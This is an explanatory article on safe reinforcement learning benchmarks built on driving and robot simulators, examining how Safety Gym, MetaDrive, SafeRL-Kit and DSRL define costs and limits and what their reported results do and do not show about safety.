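# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks built on driving simulators

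## Constrained reinforcement learning and the abstract hazards it was first tested on

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping the number of unsafe events low. Researchers compare its methods on benchmarks, which are shared simulated environments with fixed scoring rules. Some benchmarks run on driving simulators, where the unsafe events are collisions, departures from the road or lane, and broken traffic rules. An older group uses small simulated robots on a floor with forbidden zones. Both groups use the same mathematics, which does not represent people, so whether a low count of unsafe events means little harm depends on which events the designer chose to count.

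### Reward, cost and the limit

A reinforcement learning agent driving a simulated car receives a description of its surroundings several times a second, and each time chooses how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the description into a choice. After each choice, the simulator gives the agent a reward, a number such as the metres gained towards the destination. An episode is one complete run, here a single trip, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training gradually changes the policy to raise the average return.

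*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of robot tasks for studying safe reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car that earns money for each finished trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. OpenAI's remedy is to choose an acceptable collision rate in advance and then raise the fine until the agent meets it.

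For that to work, the simulator has to report collisions separately from earnings. Cost is a number that the environment returns at each step, apart from the reward, to count unsafe events. In the simplest case it is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, and with π standing for the policy, the problem is to

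maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost limit, the maximum average total cost allowed per episode. A person sets d rather than having the agent learn it.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, proposed the CMDP as the field's standard formalism. They also ranked every agent that broke the cost limit below every agent that kept it, whatever their returns. They justified using a limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. This argument is much harder to accept for collisions with people than for a robot brushing against clutter,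 because once a policy is under the limit, the optimisation does not reward it for hurting fewer people.

### A fixed penalty or an adjustable one

The older alternative is reward shaping, in which the agent maximises r − w·c, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a fixed weight. Ray and colleagues object that a designer who wants at most one collision in a thousand trips cannot work out before training which weight w will produce that rate. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight can leave the agent unable to learn anything. They also object that even a weight that eventually yields a safe policy does not keep the agent within the requirement while it is still learning.

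The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier, λ, that changes during training. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each batch of experience the algorithm moves λ in the direction of the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. Some invented numbers show one update. Suppose the car has two styles of driving. Fast driving brings a return of 30 per trip at a cost of 6, and careful driving brings 18 at a cost of 2. The limit d is 2.5, λ stands at 2, and η is 1. Leaving out the constant λd, which is the same for both styles, fast driving scores 30 − 2 × 6 = 18 and careful driving scores 18 − 2 × 2 = 14. The agent therefore drives fast and runs up an average cost of 6. The update sets λ to 2 + (6 − 2.5) = 5.5. Fast driving now scores −3 and careful driving 7, so the agent slows down.

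Its cost of 2 is then below the limit, and each further update lowers λ by 0.5. Once λ drops below 3, fast driving becomes the better choice again. Real policies change more gradually, but similar oscillations occur in practice. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 algorithms and found that Lagrangian methods tended to swing more widely around the limit than methods that project each policy update back towards the permitted set. Adding a controller that also responds to the size and trend of past violations reduced the swings.

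*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, compares the two approaches directly. It tests two versions of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores cost. One version shapes the reward by subtracting a weighted cost, and the other uses a Lagrange multiplier. Both were tested against a cost limit of 25. The shaped version kept within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. The Lagrangian version did so on seven, eight and eight. A different weight would have changed the shaped version's results, but the right weight varies by task, as Ray and colleagues point out. The Lagrangian version kept within the limit more reliably but earned less reward, and it had the highest return of any safe method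 in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level.

### What an average allows

In the invented example, an agent can get a higher return within the cost limit by sometimes driving fast than by always driving carefully. If it drives fast on one trip in eight and carefully on the other seven, its average cost is (6 + 7 × 2)/8 = 2.5, exactly the limit, and its average return is 19.5 instead of 18. This policy counts as safe even though one trip in eight has more than twice the permitted cost.

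In their benchmarks, Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of 0 or 1. A policy can meet this limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 39 episodes that have no unsafe steps and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe.

A limit on every step requires that the expected cost of the next action not exceed a threshold in any state. With a threshold of 0.025, the total over 1,000 steps can still reach 25, but the agent can no longer use low costs on an empty road to offset high costs at a busy junction. A threshold of zero permits no unsafe steps. An average limit of zero has the same effect, since costs cannot be negative. Ray and colleagues also mention two intermediate forms: a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some figure, and a cap on the average cost of the worst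 few per cent of episodes.

These stricter forms suit rare and serious harm better, but Tomilin and colleagues limit the average because that is the most common choice in the literature. They also contrast autonomous driving, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety unattainable, with the control of a nuclear reactor, where no error is acceptable. This contrast justifies a limit above zero for driving, but it does not show that the limit should be on an average.

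### Safety Gym and its successor

Safety Gym was the first widely used test bed for these ideas. Its simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat floor with one actuator for turning and another for going forwards or backwards. In the Goal task, it earns reward for approaching a green circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot reaches it. The floor also contains hazards, which are circles that incur cost but that the robot can drive through. The layout changes at random between episodes, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path. In other tasks, the robot presses buttons or pushes a box. Fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and "gremlins" (blocks that move in small circles) can also incur cost. Two other robots, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo, make movement harder.

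The cost c is 1 at each step where the robot is doing anything unsafe, whatever the source of danger, and 0 otherwise. *engine.py*, the source file that builds the environments, sets the default hazard radius to 0.3 and the default cost to 1 for each step inside a hazard.

Under this rule, a robot that takes 20 steps to cross a hazard incurs a cost of 20, and one that crosses at twice the speed incurs a cost of 10. Speed therefore reduces the cost of a violation, whereas on a road it makes a collision worse. The code has a setting that could help measure severity, a cost for vases that grows with the speed at which a struck vase moves. But another default setting converts every cost to 0 or 1, which removes that information.

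Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 such environments and scored them relative to unconstrained PPO. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as unconstrained PPO did, but earned only 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, earned 78% of the return but exceeded the limit by 59% as much. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned a return of about zero. These results show that the task and the constraint conflict, as they need to in a benchmark of this kind. The Doggo result also shows that safety scores are not enough to judge an agent, because a robot that makes no progress on its task can still score well on safety.

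Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues' successor, runs on a maintained version of the physics engine and adds more robots, multi-agent tasks, camera input, and tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The Goal task is nearly unchanged. According to the suite's documentation page *Goal*, the first constrained level has eight hazards and one vase that incurs no cost, and the second has ten hazards and ten vases that incur a cost.

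Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Geom* gives a different rule for hazards, in which the cost inside one is k × (radius − distance to the centre), where k is a constant. With k = 1 and a radius of 0.3, the cost per step is 0.3 for a robot at the exact centre, 0.1 for a robot 0.2 from the centre, and zero for one on the edge. This rule distinguishes deep intrusions from shallow ones, although depth inside a painted circle does not correspond to any injury. The distinction is lost if a later setting rounds the cost to 0 or 1, as Safety Gym's default does.

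Ji and colleagues confirmed that these tasks are still hard. On the first constrained Goal level with the Point robot, unconstrained PPO's cost was 1.93 times the limit. The Lagrangian version still exceeded the limit by half and earned 47% of PPO's reward. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, a related algorithm, stayed just under the limit and earned 72% of PPO's reward. On the first Button level with the Car robot, PPO's cost was 16 times the limit. Adding the multiplier reduced the cost to less than half the limit but lost 99% of the reward.

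### The constraints in a current suite

CRAX shows how far the abstract approach had come by 2026. Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt the idea for graphics processors, with training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites, and sorted their costs into five types:

- Hazard: a charge for touching a solid obstacle, or one that grows as the agent moves further into a zone.
- Velocity: a fixed charge for every step above a speed limit.
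- Height: a charge proportional to how far the agent rises above a ceiling.
- Contact: a charge whenever a forbidden leg touches the ground.
- Boundary: a charge for being outside the permitted area.

Several of these are graded, which is an improvement on a cost of 0 or 1. In the Pathway task, for example, a foot that lands fully in a hazard incurs a higher cost than one that clips the edge, and a fall adds more. None of the five involves another being that could be harmed. A passing score is also not always informative, since even plain PPO, which does not take cost into account, finished within the limit on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level.

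Ray and colleagues also address a more general, long-standing criticism of constrained reinforcement learning, which is that constraints only move the problem, because someone has to write the cost function and an error there produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward does. They reply that people can also teach a cost function from examples, and that prohibitions transfer between tasks more easily than goals do. For example, a robot must not physically strike a human, whatever it is building. The reply is fair, but Safety Gym cannot test that example because it contains no humans. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own suite, which does not fully incorporate constraints centred on people, and they caution that results may not carry over to complex real settings.

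### Why driving, and what to ask of its costs

Unlike the painted circles, driving has unsafe events with everyday meanings, traffic laws that already define what a driver may not do, and easily identified people at risk. It also can't be learned safely by trial and error on a public road. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for evaluating safe reinforcement learning on autonomous driving, reports that earlier algorithms needed tens of millions of interactions. A car would crash many times while learning at that rate, so it has to train in a simulator.

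Most of the work covered here was done in three simulators. MetaDrive assembles new road networks from standard pieces and returns a cost, separate from the reward, for events such as crashes and leaving the road. CARLA simulates towns in detail, including pedestrians and cyclists, and its public Leaderboard ranks agents by a driving score that combines progress along a route with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. highway-env is much simpler, showing traffic from above as moving rectangles and penalizing collisions in the reward itself.

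Five questions test whether a cost labelled "collision" is closer to harm than a cost for entering a circle, or only sounds closer. Answering them for Safety Gym gives a baseline.

1. Who can be hurt? In Safety Gym nobody can; the nearest thing to a victim is a vase.
2. How badly? A cost of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish a touch from a wreck, and a charge for each step measures how long the contact lasted.
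3. Whose fault was it? Safety Gym bills the robot for any contact, including a gremlin that circles into it while it stands still. On a road, a driver hit from behind at a red light has usually done nothing wrong.
4. How often does it happen per distance driven? Two collisions in one kilometre and two in a hundred are very different records. Safety Gym counts cost per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that hardly moves looks safe.
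5. Do near misses count? The settings in *engine.py* include a charge for coming within 0.2 of a gremlin, though Ray and colleagues describe only contact as unsafe. A car that passes a cyclist with a hand's breadth to spare has put someone in danger, and a cost that waits for contact records nothing.

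## MetaDrive's safe driving task

MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator for reinforcement learning research. Li, Peng and colleagues (*MetaDrive*, 2021) say they built it because agents trained in one simulated town often fail in another, and existing simulators had too few maps to train on. MetaDrive generates new roads. Its graphics are not photorealistic, which lets it run faster, at about 300 frames a second with ten other cars on the road. Its safe driving task, named SafeMetaDriveEnv in the code, adds obstacles to these roads.

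### Roads, traffic and obstacles

MetaDrive assembles each map from blocks, such as straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and four-way intersections. A block has settings for the number of lanes, the lane width and the curvature. It also has sockets, which are short stretches of road where another block can attach. The algorithm picks a block type and its settings at random, then rotates the block so that one of its sockets lines up with a socket on the existing network. If any new lane crosses an old one, it discards the block and tries another. After a fixed number of failures, it removes the last block it placed and continues from there. The map is complete when it has the requested number of blocks.

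MetaDrive identifies each scenario by a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so researchers can keep training and test roads separate. In the example on the *Environments* page of its documentation, the agent trains on seeds 1000 to 1999 and is tested on seeds 0 to 199.

The other cars follow fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. One of these rules is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. The traffic therefore reacts to the ego vehicle, the one the agent drives. This hides some bad driving, since an agent that cuts in front of another car incurs no cost if that car brakes in time. In the default mode, the other cars wait motionless until the ego vehicle comes near. A density setting controls the number of other cars. Over ten sample maps, the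 default density of 0.1 produced 8 cars per map on average, and a density of 0.5 produced 43.4.

The safe task also scatters traffic cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles across the lanes, so the agent often has to brake and change lanes. The accident_prob setting controls how many objects appear. On one sample map of five curves, raising it from 0.1 to its maximum of 1 increased the number of objects from 12 to 27.

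### Observation, actions and reward

The standard observation is a list of numbers, with no camera image. The list includes 240 simulated readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Each reading is the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres, scaled to between 0 and 1. The other numbers describe the car's steering, heading, speed and distance from the road's edges, and the positions of the next checkpoints on the route, which are about 50 metres apart. The list has 259 numbers in total, according to the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning toolkit.

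This description of the road is coarse. If the beams are evenly spaced around the car, neighbouring beams are 1.3 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so a traffic cone can fall between them. Each beam also measures only distance, so the agent can tell a cone from a car only by the pattern across several beams or by how the distances change over time.

An action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. In MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, for example, the action [0, 0.05] makes a car creep forward. The defaults in MetaDrive's *Configuration* let both numbers vary continuously and disable reverse, so a car that drives head-on into an obstacle cannot back away. Each action lasts 0.1 seconds by default, or five physics updates of 0.02 seconds.

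The reward at each step is

R = c₁ · R_disp + c₂ · R_speed + R_term.

R_disp is the distance in metres the car moved forward along its lane since the previous step. R_speed is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed of 80 km/h. The default weights are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. In the paper, R_term applies only at the last step, where it replaces the other two terms. It is +10 if the car has reached its destination and −5 if it has crashed or left the drivable area.

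At a steady 36 km/h, the car covers one metre per step and earns a reward of 1 + 0.1 × 36/80 = 1.045. A 300-metre route takes 300 steps and gives a return of about 322. At 72 km/h, each step earns twice as much, but the trip takes half as many steps, so the return is almost the same. On a route of fixed length, the speed term adds about the same total at any speed, although Li and colleagues describe it as an incentive to drive fast. Discounting does favour speed, because the training algorithms reduce the value of each reward by 1% for every step of delay.

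The terminal rewards are small compared with the reward for driving. The reward for arriving equals that for driving ten metres, and the penalty for crashing cancels the reward for five metres. In MetaDrive's ordinary driving task, the main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode. A car that crashes 100 metres into a 300-metre route loses the reward for the remaining 200 metres.

### How the code counts cost

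MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page with sample output from version 0.4.3, prints the cost function of MetaDriveEnv, the environment from which the safe task derives. The function starts from a cost of 0 and makes three checks in order:

1. If the car is off the road, the cost is out_of_road_cost.
2. Otherwise, if the car has hit a vehicle, the cost is crash_vehicle_cost.
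3. Otherwise, if the car has hit an object such as a cone or a warning triangle, the cost is crash_object_cost.

All three values are 1 by default. Since the function stops at the first check that applies, a car that hits another car and a cone in the same step incurs a cost of 1, and so does a car that hits two others at once. The order of the checks matters only if the values differ. For example, if a researcher raises crash_vehicle_cost to 10 to penalize collisions more than leaving the road, a car that swerves off the road and hits another vehicle there still incurs a cost of 1, because the function checks for leaving the road first.

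The cost function does not depend on speed or on who caused the collision, so a gentle bump and a crash at 80 km/h have the same cost in the step when they happen. Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each time step of a collision, so a second of scraping along another car adds 10 to the total, while a hard impact that immediately throws the cars apart adds 1. Safety Gym's hazards have the same flaw. The documentation suggests counting the cars the ego vehicle has hit by adding up the crashes recorded at each step, which is correct only if every collision lasts a single step.

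One example in the documentation could mislead users more seriously. To show that collisions appear in the cost, it puts a cone in front of the car, sets crash_object_cost to −5, and confirms that the cost is −5 when the car hits the cone. This works as a demonstration, but in training, each cone that a constrained agent hit would lower its total cost and leave more room under the limit for other violations.

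The 2021 paper by Li and colleagues lists different costs. It assigns a cost of 1 per time step for collisions with vehicles, obstacles, sidewalks and buildings, and does not mention leaving the road as a separate cost. In the documented code, touching a sidewalk has a penalty in the reward but no branch in the cost function, and hitting a building ends the episode without a cost of its own. Either event may still incur a cost if the car also counts as off the road. The two definitions probably agree on most incidents, since a car that reaches a sidewalk or a building has usually left the road, but a cost figure from 2021 may not match one from the current code, even for the same driving.

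### Why the episode continues after a crash

In MetaDrive's ordinary task, an episode ends when the car hits a vehicle or an obstacle. In the safe task, the episode continues after either kind of collision, and the simulator records the collision as a cost.

MetaDrive's safe driving task doesn't end an episode when the vehicle crashes. According to the documentation, this is because the developers want to study how safely a vehicle behaves in extremely dangerous surroundings, and because ending episodes too often makes training too hard. If every crash ended the episode, an untrained agent on a road full of cones and broken-down cars would last only seconds and rarely learn anything about the rest of the route.

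Ending every episode at the first cost would also prevent any episode's total cost from exceeding 1, so every agent would meet an average limit of 1. Total cost can separate careful agents from careless ones only if the episode continues. Letting it continue also removes the deterrent described earlier, because a crash no longer ends the trip. The agent then has to weigh reward against cost, as Li and colleagues intend.

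The documentation exempts only collisions with vehicles and objects from ending an episode, so leaving the road still ends it. Leaving the road can therefore add at most 1 to an episode's cost, whereas a collision can add 1 at every step of contact. A policy that avoids every collision but drives off the road in every episode has an average cost of exactly 1, which satisfies a limit of 1.

The arrangement also affects the success rate, the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination. A car that hits a broken-down van, pushes past it and arrives counts as a success, although on a real road the collision would have ended the trip.

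The current code may also let crashes affect the reward. Li and colleagues apply the −5 only at the end of an episode, so in their description a crash that does not end the episode does not affect the reward. The printed reward function instead applies the −5 at any step when the crash signal is on, even if the episode continues. According to MetaDrive's documentation, the safe task shares its other parameters with the ordinary one. If those include the crash penalties, each step of contact gives a reward of −5 and a cost of 1, so even an agent that ignores cost has a reason to avoid collisions. Two studies that both use "the default reward" could then weight crashes quite differently.

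### The original results

Li and colleagues published the first results for this task, which are now mainly of historical interest. They trained five agents for 500,000 steps each, or about 14 hours of simulated driving at the default step length. The constrained agents had a cost limit of 1. Two other agents learned from recordings of human driving instead. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents on maps not used in training.

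The five agents that learned by driving used three algorithms: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), PPO, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). SAC stores its past experience and reuses it many times, while PPO learns from each batch of new experience and then discards it. SAC and PPO each came in a version with reward shaping (RS) and a Lagrangian version (Lag). SAC-Lag also had a controller to damp the swings in its Lagrange multiplier.

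The two other agents learned from 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, about an hour, in which the drivers reached their destination 97% of the time. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the drivers' choices. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) estimates the long-term reward of each choice and lowers its estimates for choices that the recordings do not cover. Neither agent incurs any cost during training, because neither drives until the test.

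| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 reward (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RS | 327.13 | 3.38 | 80.1% | 1.03 |
| PPO-RS | 197.27 | 3.33 | 20.7% | 1.69 |
| SAC-Lag | 324.23 | 1.90 | 71.4% | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lag | 269.51 | 1.82 | 47.7% | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194.06 | 1.71 | 21.0% | 0.88 |
| Behaviour cloning | 101.63 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.98 |
| CQL | 156.40 | 6.82 | 11% | 4.36 |

None of the three constrained methods met the cost limit of 1 in testing. Their average costs ranged from 1.71 to 1.90. Some of the excess may come from testing on different roads from those used in training. Li and colleagues describe SAC-Lag as satisfying the constraint during training, and in a separate experiment they found that agents trained on few maps can have low costs on those maps and high costs on new ones.

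The Lagrangian version of SAC had 44% less cost than the shaped version and almost the same training reward, so Li and colleagues conclude that it gives up little reward. However, its success rate, the share of trips that reach the destination, was 71.4%, compared with 80.1% for the shaped version. Reward mostly measures distance, so an agent that stops just short of its destination loses very little of it.

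With PPO, the constraint did not seem to hurt performance. PPO-Lag had lower cost than PPO-RS, higher reward, and more than twice the success rate. In Safety Gym, by contrast, Ray and colleagues found that the multiplier removed most of PPO's return. Short training probably explains part of this difference. At the paper's batch size of 8,000, 500,000 steps give PPO only about 62 batches to learn from, and Li and colleagues attribute its weak results to its inefficient use of experience. Results from an agent that is still learning to steer are weak evidence about the trade-off between safety and progress.

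The shaped agents may also have been a weak baseline. Li and colleagues do not report the penalty's weight. If it was 1, each time step of contact cancelled the reward for about one metre of driving, and SAC-RS's total cost of 3.38 reduced its return by about 1%. A penalty that light would hardly discourage collisions, and a heavier one might have narrowed the gap to SAC-Lag. The results therefore favour the Lagrangian method over this version of reward shaping, but do not show that it is better than reward shaping with a well-chosen weight.

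SAC-Lag's second advantage, which the table does not show, was that it improved without a peak in cost per episode. SAC-RS learned fastest, but its cost peaked while it was learning most quickly. This difference would matter to anyone training a real vehicle, though it matters less for an agent that learns entirely in a simulator, where early crashes harm nobody.

CPO had the lowest cost of the constrained methods, but its runs varied widely. Its success rate averaged 21% with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and its reward averaged 194 with a standard deviation of 109, so the averages do not describe a typical CPO agent. A low average cost is also weak evidence of careful driving when some runs made little progress.

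Behaviour cloning is the clearest case of an agent that looked safe because its trips were short. It was the only method to stay within the limit, with an average cost of 1.00, which made it the safest agent by the benchmark's standard, but it reached the destination on only 1% of its trips. Reward is roughly the distance in metres, so dividing cost by reward approximates the cost per distance driven. Behaviour cloning incurred a cost of 0.98 per 100 units of reward, close to the 1.03 of SAC-RS and about two-thirds more than SAC-Lag.

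CQL, trained on the same recordings, earned more reward and succeeded more often than behaviour cloning. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that offline reinforcement learning can improve on plain imitation when data are limited. But CQL's cost was nearly seven times that of behaviour cloning and the highest in the table. An hour of competent human driving was not enough to teach either method to drive, probably in part because good drivers rarely get into the dangerous positions that a learner has to escape from.

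Based on their experiments, Li and colleagues consider algorithms like SAC more suitable for driving than algorithms like PPO. This holds for training runs of this length, but we can't tell from 500,000 steps which type would do better after ten or a hundred times as many. Li and colleagues also argue that safety research needs methods that build constraints into the policy instead of relying on hand-shaped rewards and costs, and they point to their own work on training with a human who can intervene. Later studies changed the definition of the cost, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

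### No people on the generated roads

MetaDrive's safe driving task assigns costs only for events involving a car, an object or the edge of the road. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so a low cost is not evidence of how an agent would behave near them. The simulated cars represent vehicles with people inside, so hitting one is closer to human harm than hitting one of Safety Gym's vases, but it adds the same cost as hitting a cone.

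The current documentation lists a crash_human_cost of 1.0 among MetaDrive's default costs, but the cost function printed below the list has no branch for hitting a person. The description of crash_human_cost, "yield cost when crashing to other vehicles", is the same as the one for crash_vehicle_cost. As printed, a car that hit a pedestrian while staying on the road and touching nothing else would incur a cost of 0, whereas hitting a cone would incur a cost of 1. According to the documentation, hitting a person also ends the episode, and the safe task's exception does not cover this case.

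The page shows this code only for MetaDriveEnv. It describes the cost function of ScenarioEnv, the environment that recreates recorded traffic, as "almost the same", but shows neither that function nor SafeMetaDriveEnv's version. Either of those two versions could contain the missing branch. However, MetaDrive's documentation describes the safe task separately and lists only three costs, for leaving the road, hitting a vehicle and hitting an object, which agrees with the function shown for MetaDriveEnv.

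ScenarioEnv's reward function penalises hitting a person, with a default penalty of 1, the same as for a vehicle or an object. An agent that maximises reward in recorded traffic therefore has some reason to avoid people, even if the cost function ignores them.

MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, which documents a related simulator with sidewalks, has the same mismatch. It lists a crash_human_cost setting with the same mistaken description, but the cost function it prints has no branch for people, while the reward function does. Listing a setting is therefore poor evidence that the simulator uses it, and a study that reports low cost around pedestrians in either simulator needs to show the code that counted collisions with them.

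Adding the branch would be simple because, according to the documentation, users can replace the cost function with their own. But with the listed value of 1.0, running over a person would count the same as knocking down a cone. Even if pedestrians had a higher cost, an agent using the standard observation could not easily learn to give them more room than cones, because the lidar distances do not show whether an object is a person.

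## How later studies changed the MetaDrive cost

Researchers who later used the safe driving task have changed which events carry a cost, how dense the traffic is, what limit applies and when an episode ends, but they have usually kept the name MetaDrive. So two agents tested under different settings can have nearly the same cost and drive very differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, PPO with reward shaping had an average cost of 3.33 and finished 21% of its trips. A year later, one of the agents in *SafeRL-Kit* had an average cost of 3.29 and finished 68%, on MetaDrive roads with twice the traffic density.

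### A limit close to zero

*SafeRL-Kit* argues that any inadmissible behaviour by an automated car can be catastrophic, so an agent should keep its total cost as near to zero as possible. Its cost is 1 at each step in which the car hits something or is off the road, and 0 otherwise. It also lowers the reward for these events, on the grounds that the task is too hard to learn without that signal. It sets the traffic density to twice the value in Li and colleagues' paper. According to MetaDrive's documentation page *RL Environments*, this setting has no obvious relationship to the number of cars, so doubling it need not exactly double that number.

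The toolkit compares five methods. Safety Layer learns a linear model of how the next step's cost depends on steering and acceleration, then changes each action the agent chooses as little as needed to bring the predicted cost down to 0.02. Recovery RL trains two policies, one to make progress and one to escape danger. A separate network estimates the risk of a future violation, and the second policy takes over whenever that estimate exceeds 0.1.

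The other three build the limit into the training objective. One is the Lagrangian method, adapted to reuse stored experience. Feasible Actor-Critic replaces the single multiplier λ with a neural network that produces a different multiplier for each situation, so that a low cost on easy trips cannot pay for a high cost on hard ones. Exact Penalty Optimization, the developers' own proposal, goes back to a fixed weight but applies it only to the excess over the limit. The agent maximises

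Q − κ · max(0, Q_c − ε),

where Q and Q_c are the expected future reward and cost, ε is the limit of 0.1 and κ is the weight, set to 5. An expected cost of 0.3 brings a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1, and one of 0.05 brings none. Ordinary reward shaping would penalise both. The developers cite a theorem that this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, so the designer still has to choose a weight, but the choice is more forgiving. In their tests, a κ that was too small could keep the cost from settling, while all sufficiently large values gave nearly the same learning curves.

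Each agent trained for one million steps, with five random seeds.

| Method in SafeRL-Kit | Success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 73% | 12.91 |
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.18 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.23 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 73% | 4.29 |

Feasible Actor-Critic and Exact Penalty Optimization clearly had lower costs than Safety Layer and Recovery RL, for a similar or slightly lower success rate. The Lagrangian result is too uncertain to rank, since its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 14. The developers attribute Safety Layer's high cost to its linear model and short lookahead. At MetaDrive's default step length, it looks a tenth of a second ahead. A car at 72 km/h travels two metres in that time, and by then a collision may be unavoidable.

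None of the five came near zero. The limit of 0.1 is not directly comparable with the totals in the table because it applies to a discounted cost, in which a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37 of a collision now. But even the lowest total, 3.29, gives a discounted cost of about 0.33 if spread evenly over a full 1,000 steps, which is more than three times the limit. With shorter episodes, the discounted cost would be even higher.

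Recovery RL originally assumed that an episode ends at the first violation. The developers of *SafeRL-Kit* tried this rule and dropped it, because agents whose episodes kept stopping early could not learn to drive. This is the same problem that led MetaDrive's designers to let the safe task continue after a crash. The developers did keep the formula that went with the rule:

Q_risk = c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_risk(next step),

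where c is the current cost and γ is the discount of 0.99. When c is 1, the second term vanishes and the estimate is exactly 1. This keeps the estimate from growing too large, which is why they retained it. It also means that the estimate ignores everything after the first violation, while the reported cost goes on rising with each further step of contact. Recovery RL therefore minimised a different quantity from the one in the table. The developers attribute its high cost mainly to errors in the risk estimate, but this mismatch may have contributed.

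### Recorded trips and a cost for speeding

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a set of recordings for 38 safe reinforcement learning tasks. Offline agents, like CQL in Li and colleagues' tests, learn only from such recordings. Nine of the tasks use MetaDrive, combining three levels of road difficulty (easy, medium and hard) with three levels of traffic (sparse, mean and dense). Each task has 1,000 recorded trips of up to 1,000 steps.

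For the driving tasks, Liu and colleagues varied how aggressively the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the ego vehicle, so their recordings include both careful and reckless trips. Total costs reach 85 on the easy and hard roads and 50 on the medium ones. This avoids a weakness of the human recordings that Li and colleagues used, which probably contained few dangerous situations.

The cost in these tasks comes from collisions, leaving the road, and speeding. Liu and colleagues do not state the speed at which the speeding cost begins or how large it is, so readers have to look up both values in the code. The standard MetaDrive documentation cannot be relied on for them, because DSRL's installation instructions specify a simulator from a separate repository, metadrive_clean.

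The missing formula matters because speeding lasts much longer than most collisions. Suppose that each step above the speed limit adds 1, as each step of a collision does. One second of speeding then adds 10, which equals ten separate one-step collisions and reaches the strictest DSRL limit. A smaller penalty, or one that grows with the excess speed, would change how much speeding counts relative to collisions. Without the formula, a reader cannot tell whether an agent with a low cost avoids other cars or merely drives slowly. Including speed is useful because it penalises a dangerous choice before anyone is hit, but the combined total doesn't show how much of the cost comes from speeding and how much from collisions.

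Some later papers do not give the full definition of the cost. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the nine DSRL tasks and describes their cost as collisions and off-road driving. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) likewise mentions only collisions with vehicles and leaving the road. A reader of either description would assume that a lower cost means fewer crashes.

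### What a normalised cost of 1 allows

Liu and colleagues report cost as a fraction of the limit:

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε).

Here C is the agent's average total cost per episode, κ is now the cost limit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 or less counts as safe. They test each method on MetaDrive with limits of 10, 20 and 40, and average the three results.

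An agent can pass on this average while exceeding one of the limits. An agent with a cost of 15 at every limit has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so it counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit by half. An agent with the same cost at all three limits passes if that cost is no more than about 17. *Monotone Viability Learning* instead applies a single limit of 10 to every task, so an agent with a cost of 15 fails with a normalised cost of 1.5.

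Reward has a different scale, on which 0 is the lowest return observed on a task and 1 is the highest, though values can fall slightly outside that range. It does not measure how many trips reached their destination.

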